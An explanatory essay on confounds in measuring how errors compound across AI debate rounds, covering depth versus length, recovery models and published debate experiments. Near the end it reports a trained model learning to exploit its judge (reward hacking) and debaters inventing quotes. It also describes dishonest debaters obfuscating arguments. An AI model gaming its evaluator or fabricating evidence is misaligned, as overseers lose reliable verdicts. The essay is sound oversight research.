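# Confounds in measuring how errors compound across debate rounds

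## Debate, rounds and depth: what the experiments try to measure

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know or understand more than their overseers. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) framed this as a zero-sum training game in which the models learn, over many games, whatever wins. The method is useful only if telling the truth is a good way to win, and the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

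They illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known neither fact at the start, but each debater had a reason to raise the one that hurt the other's case.

Irving and colleagues' guarantees assume perfect play, but real debaters make mistakes. An argument about a hard question may have many steps, each depending on the one below, so a small error rate per step could lead to a large rate of wrong verdicts. This is called compounding, where accuracy falls with depth because a mistake at one level spoils the levels that depend on it. Researchers look for it by running debates of different lengths and plotting judge accuracy (the share of debates in which the judge picks the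 correct answer) against the number of rounds. How much this curve can show about compounding depends on what changes when a debate gets longer.

### Hidden stories, verified quotes and consultancy

To test debate, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and debaters who are more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested simulating greater ability by showing the debaters something the judge can't see. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It chose correctly 88.9% of the time when each debater selected three of the pixels, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

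Debate experiments on text usually use a reading-comprehension dataset. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions on English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Debate experiments draw on its HARD subset, which is the roughly half of the questions that most annotators got wrong when they had 45 seconds per question to skim the text. The texts are mainly old science fiction stories, so a judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

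Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, built the set-up that later work copied. Two people read a story and debate a question about it. The honest debater argues for the correct answer and the dishonest debater for a tempting wrong one; these labels refer only to the assigned answers. The judge never sees the story. Each speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, and the software highlights genuine quotes so that the judge can trust them. After each round, the judge can ask questions, gives a probability for each answer and decides whether to continue, which slightly lowers the judge's score. Judges were right 84% of the time.

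Later experiments used language models as debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length at three rounds and capped each speech at 150 words. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. Verifying the debaters' quotes mattered a great deal because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story and the judge would be unable to tell.

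A high score doesn't show that having an opponent helped, since the judge might have done as well by questioning one expert. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The expert's answer is correct half of the time. They doubled the expert's text allowance so that a round has room for as much argument as a round of debate. Accuracy under consultancy was 74%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

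Debate's lead over consultancy has held up fairly well, but its lead over an unaided judge has not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, and debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks when the consultant's side was randomly assigned. Debate clearly beat an unaided judge only where the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on unfamiliar technologies with no hidden text and three turns per debater. Human judges improved from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while results for weaker model judges improved in some cases and worsened in others. All these comparisons can show whether an opponent helps at a given length, but not how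 accuracy changes as the argument gets deeper.

### A further round and a further level

A turn is a single speech, and a round is one turn by each side. A claim that breaks into sub-claims, each of which may break down again, forms an argument tree. A debate in the style of Irving and colleagues follows one path down that tree. The depth of an argument is the number of successive sub-claims on which the disputed answer depends, from the root claim down to the one the judge checks.

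A smaller version of their prime-counting example illustrates this. Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), so Alice is the dishonest debater. She must split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that one, and they repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges.

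| Level | Claim that Bob disputes | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 7 primes below 16 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 is prime | It is 3 × 5 |

The judge checks that the halves add up and then tests one number. The depth is four, and doubling the range from 16 to 32 would make it five.

Now suppose that Bob miscounts at level 2 and points to the numbers from 8 to 11, where Alice has correctly claimed one prime. Alice can tell the truth from there on. The path ends at a true statement, such as that 11 is prime, and the judge confirms it. Alice wins with a false answer at the root, even though the judge made no error. Each further level gives Bob another such choice to get wrong.

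A further round on the same claim can correct a mistake without adding depth. If the rules let the two sides speak again about the range from 8 to 15 before moving down, Bob can recount and redirect his challenge to the numbers from 12 to 15. The debate is then one round longer, but its depth is still four.

Extra rounds and extra levels can offset each other, as some invented figures show. Suppose the honest debater slips one time in ten at each level, any uncorrected slip loses the debate, and a second round on the same claim catches half of the slips. In a debate with a single level, the second round cuts the chance of losing from 10% to 5%. Adding a second level instead raises it to 19%. With two levels and two rounds on each, it is 9.75%. An experimenter who compared this four-round debate with the original one-round debate would see an almost flat accuracy curve, even though mistakes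 at one level were still spoiling the next.

The distinction between length and depth hardly arises in the original theory, because the two grow together. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater who switches arguments loses immediately, which rules out Bob's recount, and each further statement takes the dispute one step deeper. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work in practice, with one model defending a large change to a body of software and the other reviewing it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the reviewer picks out one call to a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

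Nothing in the rules makes debates about QuALITY stories descend in this way. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds as the minimum that would let debaters criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third, and all three rounds may concern the same claim. The judge reads the whole transcript, whereas in the original protocol, as they acknowledge, judging one sub-component is enough to settle the debate. The dataset doesn't record depth either. Pang and colleagues asked annotators how much of the passage a question required, from a sentence or two up to most of the text, but this measures how widely the evidence is spread. A question about a character's mood might draw on the entire story and still need only one inference, while a question about two adjacent sentences could need a chain of four.

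Adding rounds to a QuALITY debate mostly adds chances to reply, along with an unknown amount of depth. The resulting curve is easily misread as evidence about depth, especially when papers use "depth" to mean the number of rounds. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, calls its number of discussion rounds "deliberation depth", and *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), on optimisation problems, calls it "debate depth". Both study groups of models that discuss a problem among themselves, a format that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes from debate before a judge. Judged debates raise the same difficulty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where models learn from another model's verdicts, an extra rebuttal turn helped a deliberately weakened judge but made no difference to the standard one. This result is evidence about rebuttal,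 but it doesn't show what another dependent level would have done.

### The effect of depth and the effect of length

The quantity that bears on compounding is the change in the chance of a wrong verdict caused by one more dependent level, with everything else fixed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines "debate error" as the deviation of a debate's outcome from the true answer. With two possible answers the outcome is simply right or wrong, and the effect of depth is

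Δ(d) = P(wrong verdict | depth d + 1, x) − P(wrong verdict | depth d, x)

where the experimenter sets the depth, and x stands for the rest of the conditions: the judge, the debaters, the difficulty of each single step, the length of the transcript and the opportunities for reply.

Depth is hard to vary on its own because each new level needs at least a few words of argument. Suppose an experimenter compares a tree of depth two with one of depth four. If each level gets one round, the deeper debate is twice as long. If both debates get four rounds, their lengths match, but the shallow one has two spare rounds in which debaters can correct mistakes. Neither comparison isolates depth, so a good design has to vary depth and rounds separately and also control the amount of text.

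The total effect of a longer debate is a different quantity. To measure it, the experimenter sets the number of rounds and lets everything else change as a result. The transcript grows, the judge tires, the debaters produce more quotes, and perhaps the argument gets deeper. Transcript length is part of this effect because it is one way a longer debate helps or harms the judge. For the effect of depth alone, transcript length is a confound, because it changes along with the number of rounds and affects accuracy by a route other than compounding. Some problems distort both quantities. When judges decide when to stop, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, hard questions may get longer debates, and accuracy would then be lower in long debates even if length did no harm.

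Only the total effect of adding rounds matters to a developer who is choosing between three rounds and five for the same judge, the same debaters and similar questions. The developer wants to know which number gives better verdicts, and has no obvious use for an estimate of the effect of depth with transcript length held constant. An experiment that assigns the number of rounds at random would be enough for this choice.

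Improving bad verdicts requires knowing what caused them. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly and tagged the causes, often several per debate. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could rebut the other. These percentages come from only about two dozen debates, so the exact ranking means little. But the causes call for different remedies. Stronger debaters would address the unused evidence, and training or a compulsory second round would help the judge.

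Neither remedy addresses what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the honest debater can't find the false one, even when both know that there is one. They changed the protocol so that one debater puts probabilities on the other's sub-claims, and wins if neither side can locate a flaw. They prove that this works under certain assumptions, including that a correct argument must not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A developer who saw only that accuracy fell in longer debates couldn't tell whether to improve the judge, improve the debaters or change the rules in this way.

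How far the curve can be extrapolated also depends on why accuracy drops. Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds, but counting the primes among all 64-bit numbers by repeated halving takes 64 levels. Irving and colleagues worried that a person might be unable to follow a whole debate even when each step is checkable. If that is why accuracy drops between two rounds and six, a protocol that shows the judge only the final disputed claim and its immediate context could avoid much of the loss, and extrapolating the six-round curve would overestimate the loss in the 64-level debate. If accuracy drops because honest debaters take a wrong branch, shortening what the judge reads would not prevent it, and a modest loss over six levels could become a near-certain wrong verdict by the sixty-fourth.

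## How errors could multiply, and why one curve fits several causes

### Mistakes that nobody repairs

In the simplest model of compounding, the honest debater has to get every level right and nobody repairs a mistake. Let ε be the per-step error rate, which is the chance that the honest debater goes wrong at one level, given that everything before it was right. If ε is the same at every level, the chance of a correct verdict at depth d is

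P(correct) = (1 − ε)^d

An error rate of 5% per level gives 95% accuracy at depth one, 81% at depth four and 74% at depth six. Counting the primes among 64-bit numbers takes 64 levels, which reduces accuracy to 4%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same model to AI agents working on software and research tasks. If a task is a series of subtasks that must all succeed, doubling its length squares the chance of success. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A debater with a 5% error rate per level has a half-life of between 13 and 14 levels.

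Deep debates therefore need very low error rates per step. Keeping wrong verdicts to 5% over 64 levels would take a per-step rate of about 0.08%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes the claim that a system trained by debate has an error rate of at most ε, but this ε applies to the whole system, not to one step.

The formula's prediction depends on which levels are counted. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the common argument that language models must fail on long outputs because every token carries some risk of error. They argue that correctness depends on a few decisive tokens, so reliability can fall much more slowly than the total length suggests. The same could be true of debates. If four of six levels are too easy to get wrong, the honest debater faces a real risk of error at only two, and accuracy is 90% rather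 than 74%.

Errors can also grow without an outright mistake. One debater may assign slightly wrong probabilities to sub-claims, and these small errors can build up in the tree. The stability assumption of Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits how fast they can grow. The formula above leaves out this growth because it treats each level as either right or wrong.

### Whether correlated errors make things worse

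Recent papers disagree about the effect of correlated errors, where a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another more likely. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers use "error rate" to mean two different things.

The error rate at a given level can mean the share of all debates with an error at that level, whatever happened earlier. Statisticians call this the marginal rate. Suppose there are 100 debates of ten levels each, and five of the debates have an error at any given level, which makes 50 errors in all. If the errors are independent, about 60 debates are flawless. If they are perfectly correlated, the same five debates contain all 50 errors and the other 95 are flawless. If no debate has more than one error, 50 are flawless. So at a fixed marginal rate, positive correlation raises the chance of a flawless debate.

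The error rate can also mean the chance of an error after a correct history, which is how ε is defined here. The chance of getting through two levels is the chance of getting through the first, times the chance of getting through the second after succeeding at the first. Extending this to any depth gives

P(no mistake) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_d)

where each level can have its own rate. This is exact whether or not errors are correlated. One mistake may well lead to others, but by then the chain is no longer flawless.

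Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained small models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and used (1 − ε)^L to explain their failures, where L is the number of moves. They assume independent errors and say the formula gives an upper bound on success, because positive correlation "can only reduce the actual success rate". This is wrong whichever way ε is defined. Positive correlation raises the success rate if ε is the marginal error rate, and makes no difference if ε is the error rate after a correct history. The puzzles don't quite fit the formula either, since a model could take up to twice the minimum number of moves and could therefore undo a poor one.

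*CRISP* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, makes a similar mistake. It calculates how much accuracy should improve when a model writes fewer tokens, assuming that each token independently risks introducing an error. It calls this a lower bound on the benefit because in practice one false step leads to others. But if errors were perfectly correlated and each token's error rate stayed the same, shortening the chain wouldn't help. The paper's worked example gives a relative improvement of about 26% for one model on a mathematics benchmark, but measured accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.3%, a relative gain of less than 4%.

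Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, avoid the problem by defining the error rate as the chance of error after a correct history. They found that one error makes the next more likely, and they rightly note that their bound on flawless chains still holds. Guo (2026), in a doctoral thesis with the same main title, proves that success is at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps if the chance of error is at most ε after every possible history. Guo adds that dependence between steps could push the result in either direction, which is true for marginal rates, but the theorem's assumption rules out a success rate below (1 − ε)^n.

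Error rates can also rise along the chain. Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, multiply success rates that each assume the previous step was right, and they let these rates shrink exponentially from step to step. Guo and colleagues also let ε grow with depth, starting at 2% for GPT-4o and rising by about 0.1 percentage points per step. In both models, success falls faster than (1 − ε)^d because later steps are harder, whether or not errors are correlated. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated their rates from the overall accuracy curve and didn't measure them after correct histories. Their estimates therefore assume that errors of this kind produced the curve.

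An experimenter who tests the honest debater on isolated levels gets a marginal error rate. Suppose that half of the questions carry a 10% risk of error at every level and the other half carry none. The tests would give an average error rate of 5%, which, compounded over ten levels, would predict 60% accuracy. Actual accuracy would be 67%, because the errors cluster on the risky half.

### When mistakes get repaired

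Now let r be the recovery rate, which is the chance that an earlier mistake is put right at a given later step. If A_d is the accuracy at depth d, the accuracy one level further down is

A_(d+1) = (1 − ε)A_d + r(1 − A_d)

The first term covers debates that were on course for the right verdict and stay there, and the second covers debates that get back on course. Accuracy stops changing when losses and repairs balance, at π = r/(ε + r). Each level multiplies the distance from π by 1 − ε − r, so a debate that starts on course has accuracy

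A_d = π + (1 − π)(1 − ε − r)^d

Without recovery, r and π are zero and this reduces to (1 − ε)^d.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent equation for language models that revise their own answers. They measured how often a model kept a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one in a single revision, then used the two rates to predict accuracy over five revisions. The predictions closely matched the measured curves across eight models and eight datasets. Because each model revised its answer to the same question, this supports using the equation for extra rounds on one claim, but is weaker evidence about extra levels.

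Recovery is possible even under rules that don't let the honest debater go back, because the dishonest debater can slip too. In the prime-counting example, Bob wrongly challenges Alice's true claim that there is one prime from 8 to 11. The prime is 11. If Alice now miscounts and places it between 8 and 9, there is a false statement on the path again and Bob can still win. If the two debaters are equally prone to slips, then r = ε, π is one half, and

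A_d = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^d

This curve levels off at 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. The table shows how much difference recovery makes when ε is 5%.

| Depth | No recovery | r = 5% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 83% | 86% |
| 6 | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 81% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 80% |
| 64 | 4% | 50% | 80% |

At 64 levels, the same per-step error rate can lead to almost certain failure or 80% accuracy, depending on the recovery rate r. At six levels, the columns are still close. With 100 debates, the standard error on an accuracy of about 75% is four percentage points, which is more than the gap between no recovery and r = 5%. Short debates are therefore weak evidence about which column a deep debate would follow.

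A mistake can also do more damage as a debate continues. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models the collective accuracy of debaters who sometimes accept an invalid argument. If they accept only valid arguments, longer debates bring them steadily closer to the truth. Once they accept an invalid one, they have ruled out the truth, and further arguments can take them further from it. When debaters can make this mistake, strategies that involve less arguing do better in long debates.

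### Three causes of one curve

With ε and r both at 5%, accuracy is ½ + ½·0.9^d. At least three quite different situations produce exactly this curve.

In the flip world, the case just described, the debaters are equally likely to make mistakes, and each level has a 5% chance of reversing the outcome.

In the mixed world, debates on half of the questions always end correctly. On the other half, the honest debater has a 10% chance of going wrong at each level and never recovers. After d levels, accuracy is 100% on the immune half and 0.9^d on the vulnerable half, so the average is ½ + ½·0.9^d.

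In the lost-judge world, neither debater makes a mistake that affects the outcome. The judge follows the whole transcript with probability 0.9^d and otherwise guesses. Guesses are right half the time, so accuracy is 0.9^d + ½(1 − 0.9^d), which is again ½ + ½·0.9^d.

The curves are identical at every depth, so running more debates would only measure the same curve more precisely. But errors don't compound in the lost-judge world, since no mistake at one level spoils the levels that depend on it. The curve alone therefore can't show whether errors are compounding, or how fast.

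Showing the judge only the last sub-claim would help in the lost-judge world but not in the other two. In the mixed world, finding out which questions are vulnerable would help most. At 64 levels, accuracy is about 50% in all three worlds, but in the mixed world this average combines questions that debate nearly always gets right with questions that it nearly always gets wrong. A developer who could tell them apart could still use debate for the questions it gets right.

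### Why the error rate seems to fall with depth

In the mixed world, the error rate on any one question never changes, but the average rate appears to fall. If half of 200 questions are immune and the other half have a 10% chance of going wrong at each level, 10 of the 200 debates go wrong at the first level, which is 5%. After ten levels, all 100 immune questions are still on course, but only about 35 of the vulnerable ones are. At the eleventh level, 10% of those 35 go wrong, which is between three and four debates out of 135, or 2.6%. The rate falls without any improvement by the debaters, because the vulnerable questions drop out and the average increasingly reflects the immune ones.

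An experimenter who saw only the average could easily conclude that debaters become more reliable as an argument gets deeper, or that they are good at repairing mistakes. Ord discusses the same ambiguity in data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that the graph combines people of different ability. He notes that mixing easier and harder tasks would have the same effect for AI agents.

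*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a success curve of the kind METR fits, if it isn't too steep, can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. Later analyses of METR's data, including one by Ord, concluded that agents' failure rates decline during a task, but that doesn't follow from the curve. More data of the same kind would not show which pattern is correct.

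If every question has a constant error rate and no recovery, mixing questions can make the average rate fall with depth but can't make it rise. Such mixing alone therefore can't explain the rising rate that Guo and colleagues infer for GPT-4o on permutation puzzles. The rise could still reflect harder individual steps in the deeper puzzles, because the study compared different puzzles at different depths.

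### Data that would separate the three causes

Repeating the debate on each question can show whether some questions are more prone to error than others. In the flip world, the second debate is independent of the first, so the chance that both verdicts are right is the square of the accuracy. In the mixed world, the chance is higher because the immune questions get the right verdict both times. The table gives the results at depth six for this and two other measurements.

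| Measurement at depth six | Flip world | Mixed world | Lost-judge world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a single debate | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Both of two debates correct | 58.6% | 64.1% | 58.6% |
| Debates in which no slip changes the path | 73.5% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Accuracy with an infallible judge | 76.6% | 76.6% | 100% |

The gap between 58.6% and 64.1% is small, but it grows to about 11 percentage points at depth ten. The mixed world's 64.1% is also the accuracy of a single debate at depth 12. Zhao proves the general case. If each question has a constant error rate and nobody recovers, two debates at one depth both succeed exactly as often as one debate at twice that depth, however much the questions differ. If both succeed more often than that, the error rate on individual questions must, on average, rise with depth. An experimenter can use this comparison to study the error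 rate within questions without knowing which ones are hard.

Zhao applied the test to METR's repeated runs. For the five frontier models in an earlier release of the data, the results suggested that failure rates rise during a task, but the results from a later release depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test assumes that a task's length is unrelated to its difficulty per minute. Zhao concludes that settling the question would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. Experimenters could do this for debates by extending an argument tree one level at a time.

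Correlated errors are a particular problem when debates are repeated. The 58.6% figure for the lost-judge world assumes that the judge loses track independently each time. If the judge instead loses track on the same questions in both debates and makes a fresh guess each time, both verdicts are right in 64.9% of cases, which is close to the figure for the mixed world. A person may remember the first debate, and a model with little randomness in its output may repeat the same lapse. Zhao finds that correlation between runs can make the failure rate falsely appear to rise, and recommends comparing runs from separate batches. For debates, this would mean using fresh samples from the debaters and, where possible, different judges.

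Even ideal repetition cannot distinguish the flip world from the lost-judge world, so the experimenter has to examine the steps within each debate. A record of whether each disputed sub-claim was true would show where the path first went wrong. In the flip world, 73.5% of debates at depth six have no reversals, and another 3.1% have an even number of reversals, which cancel out. In the lost-judge world, every path is sound and the judge causes all the wrong verdicts. Replacing the judge with a program that checks the last sub-claim would confirm the source of the errors, because accuracy would rise to 100% in the lost-judge world and stay the same in the flip world. An experimenter can repeat a debate on a QuALITY question, but the path record and the program both require an argument tree in which the experimenter knows whether every sub-claim is true.

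## What published round-count experiments found and what else they changed

In published experiments, extra rounds have lowered accuracy for some judges, raised it for others and often made no clear difference. Each added round also brought other changes, such as more text or new instructions or quotes, and any of these could have affected the verdicts.

Parrish and colleagues ran the earliest experiments in 2022, one with one-turn debates and one with two-turn debates, using human debaters and judges and questions from QuALITY. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither significantly improved judge accuracy. Michael and colleagues later found that debate helped when it could run for longer, but the extra length may not explain their result, because they also hid the story from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists the earlier experiments among those with a visible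 passage. The strength of the debaters mattered too, as Kenton and colleagues note that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced Michael and colleagues' human debaters.

### Up to six rounds on QuALITY

Khan and colleagues tested debates of one to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions. GPT-4-Turbo played both sides. It wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and a selecting model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed high. Model judges did best after one or two rounds.

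At Khan and colleagues' usual cap of 150 words per speech, a one-round debate has at most 300 words and a six-round debate has at most 1,800. The judge also sees more quotes in the six-round debate, and the selecting model picks twelve speeches for their persuasiveness instead of two.

GPT-4-Turbo selected the speeches and was also the judge that held steady. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate when a different model had picked the speeches, which they attributed to the two models' different preferences. GPT-3.5-Turbo may therefore have done worse in long debates partly because another model had chosen every speech, not only because it was a weaker judge.

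It is also unclear how Khan and colleagues produced the shorter debates. They write that they ran debates "for up to 6 rounds", which could mean that they ran separate debates of each length, or that they ran six-round debates and showed the judge only the opening rounds. Cutting long debates short gives a more precise comparison, because the short and long transcripts begin with the same speeches. But a debater who expects to speak again may save some evidence for later. Kenton and colleagues, who adapted their prompts from Khan and colleagues, told debaters not to write a closing summary "because more debate rounds will follow". If Khan and colleagues did cut their debates, the short ones may have been weaker than debates planned to be short, and the true decline for weak judges could be larger than the measured one.

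### Three explanations for the decline

Khan and colleagues suggest that weaker judges can't deliberate effectively as the rounds continue, that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive, and that the honest debater chooses poor quotes. Their data don't show which of these is right.

The explanation about persuasiveness mostly restates the result, because Khan and colleagues measure a debater's persuasiveness by how often the judge picks its answer. When judge accuracy falls, the dishonest debater wins more often, so it counts as more persuasive whatever the cause. Their one separate measurement showed the opposite trend. As the rounds went on, GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the selecting model, gave the dishonest debater's speeches a lower chance of winning and the honest debater's a higher one. That fits GPT-4-Turbo's steady accuracy as a judge, but it doesn't show how GPT-3.5-Turbo reacted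 to the same speeches.

Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had used evidence poorly in 67% of them. Often the story contained a decisive quote that the honest debater never used, or the debater repeated a quote from an earlier round. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Since these debates all had three rounds, the review can't show whether quoting got worse in later rounds. If quoting were equally poor at every debate length, accuracy would be lower at every length but wouldn't fall as rounds were added.

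Comparing the judges gives some support to the explanation about deliberation. If GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo read the same transcripts, as different judges did elsewhere in the paper, both saw the same debater mistakes, so the difference between their curves must come from the judges. However, GPT-4-Turbo's steady accuracy doesn't show whether the debaters' mistakes accumulated, because a strong judge might spot misleading quotes and discount them. Rewriting the honest debater's speeches with the best available quotes and showing the new transcripts to both judges would help distinguish poor quoting from poor deliberation.

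Judge accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of rounds. Consultancy transcripts could grow as much as debate transcripts, so more text evidently doesn't always make a judge less accurate. But the judge also asked the consultant questions, and Khan and colleagues suspect that this made the judge less ready to agree. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive over the rounds, and accuracy rose because the dishonest ones' persuasiveness fell more.

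### Debates in which rebuttals barely mattered

Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect, but the cut also removed all rebuttal. They prompted debaters to open their case in round one, attack the opponent's argument in round two and answer the opponent's criticisms in round three. Both sides wrote at the same time, so neither could respond to the other in round one.

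The result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each of nine tasks, so a real change of five points on one task could easily go unnoticed. Pooling tasks narrows the margin of error, but a gain on one task could then cancel a loss on another.

They also offer a reason for the lack of improvement in Khan and colleagues' debates: the first round may already settle most QuALITY questions. Judges in that study did better with the debaters' quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. If a judge mainly needs the right quote, later rounds can add little, and a flat accuracy curve shows only that the questions didn't require much argument.

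*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed rebuttals from debates in which the judge could see everything. In each debate, a proposer model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic model decided whether it agreed with the solution. Both argued for their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairings of debater and judge models.

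Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the pairings and made no difference in the other two. The measure was macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

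The paper attributes the difference between the pairings to two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. This advantage, the critic-judge gap, was about zero or slightly negative in the two unsuccessful pairings. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. In the successful pairings, judges in debates worked through the problem themselves in 91–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the unsuccessful pairings, they did so in 16–53% and otherwise tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Both conditions held in the same three pairings, which also had the most capable models, so the results can't show how much each condition matters.

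It makes sense that rebuttals add little when both conditions hold. The judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of their critics, which suggests that they had already gotten most of the critic's information from its opening.

Even so, 94% agreement leaves room for substantial correction. Suppose a judge is right in 80 of 100 cases after the openings, and rebuttals change six verdicts. If they correct three of the 20 wrong verdicts and overturn three of the 80 right ones, accuracy stays at 80%, but the recovery rate is 15% and fewer than 4% of the right verdicts are lost. Accuracy can therefore stay level after one extra exchange even when the recovery rate is high enough to matter a great deal in a long argument.

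Judges in the two unsuccessful pairings also seem to have done more of their own checking when they saw rebuttals. They did so in 16% and 25% of the reviewed correct verdicts when they saw only the openings, and in 31% and 53% when they saw the full debate, but their scores didn't improve. Although the reviewed samples were small, they suggest that an extra round can change a judge's behaviour without changing its accuracy.

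### A rebuttal that helped a weak judge

In contrast to Khan and colleagues' result, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that an extra rebuttal helped a weakened judge. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, using the judge's verdicts as the reward, and compared three formats. In A, the judge sees only Alice's solution. AB adds a critique by Bob, and ABA adds Alice's rebuttal.

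With the standard judge, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% under AB and 72.6% under A, compared with 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. AB's main advantage came later in training. Under A, Alice learned to exploit the judge, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily, while under AB that correlation stayed stable for much longer. ABA showed no further benefit in preliminary experiments.

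The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, ABA did better than AB, and AB better than A, both in how well the judge's accuracy held up and in how many problems Alice solved. The extra rebuttal brought Alice's accuracy close to the level AB had reached with the standard judge.

This comparison changes much more than one speech, because the researchers trained the debaters separately under each format. Moving from A to AB also meant cutting the learning rate to a quarter and devoting about half of the training to Bob. ABA gives Alice the last word and changes both debaters' incentives throughout training. The cause isn't obvious from the transcripts either. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotes or accused Alice of misreading the question, and Alice's rebuttals used capital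 letters and accusations. Yet the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics under ABA than under AB. Hiding the rebuttals from the judge in debates between models trained under ABA would show how much the rebuttals contribute.

Khan and colleagues' weak judge depended on the debaters' quotes. The weakened judge here could see the whole solution, and the debaters had learned from its verdicts over many games. Either difference might explain why extra turns hurt one weak judge and helped the other.

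### Error accumulation, dead loops and second thoughts

Some researchers attribute a decline in performance in long debates to accumulating errors. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used debate to decide whether a model had responded harmfully to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. A critic argues that the response is unsafe, a defender argues that it is safe, and a judge decides. They measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

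Kappa rose from 0.571 without debate to 0.696 with one round, 0.714 with two and 0.733 with three, then fell to 0.726 with four and 0.722 with five. Lin and colleagues conclude that too much debate introduces "noise and error accumulation". But the drop after three rounds is less than a tenth of the gain from the first round, and they give no margins of error for these scores. They also didn't check whether later speeches relied on earlier mistakes, so compounding errors may not have caused the decline.

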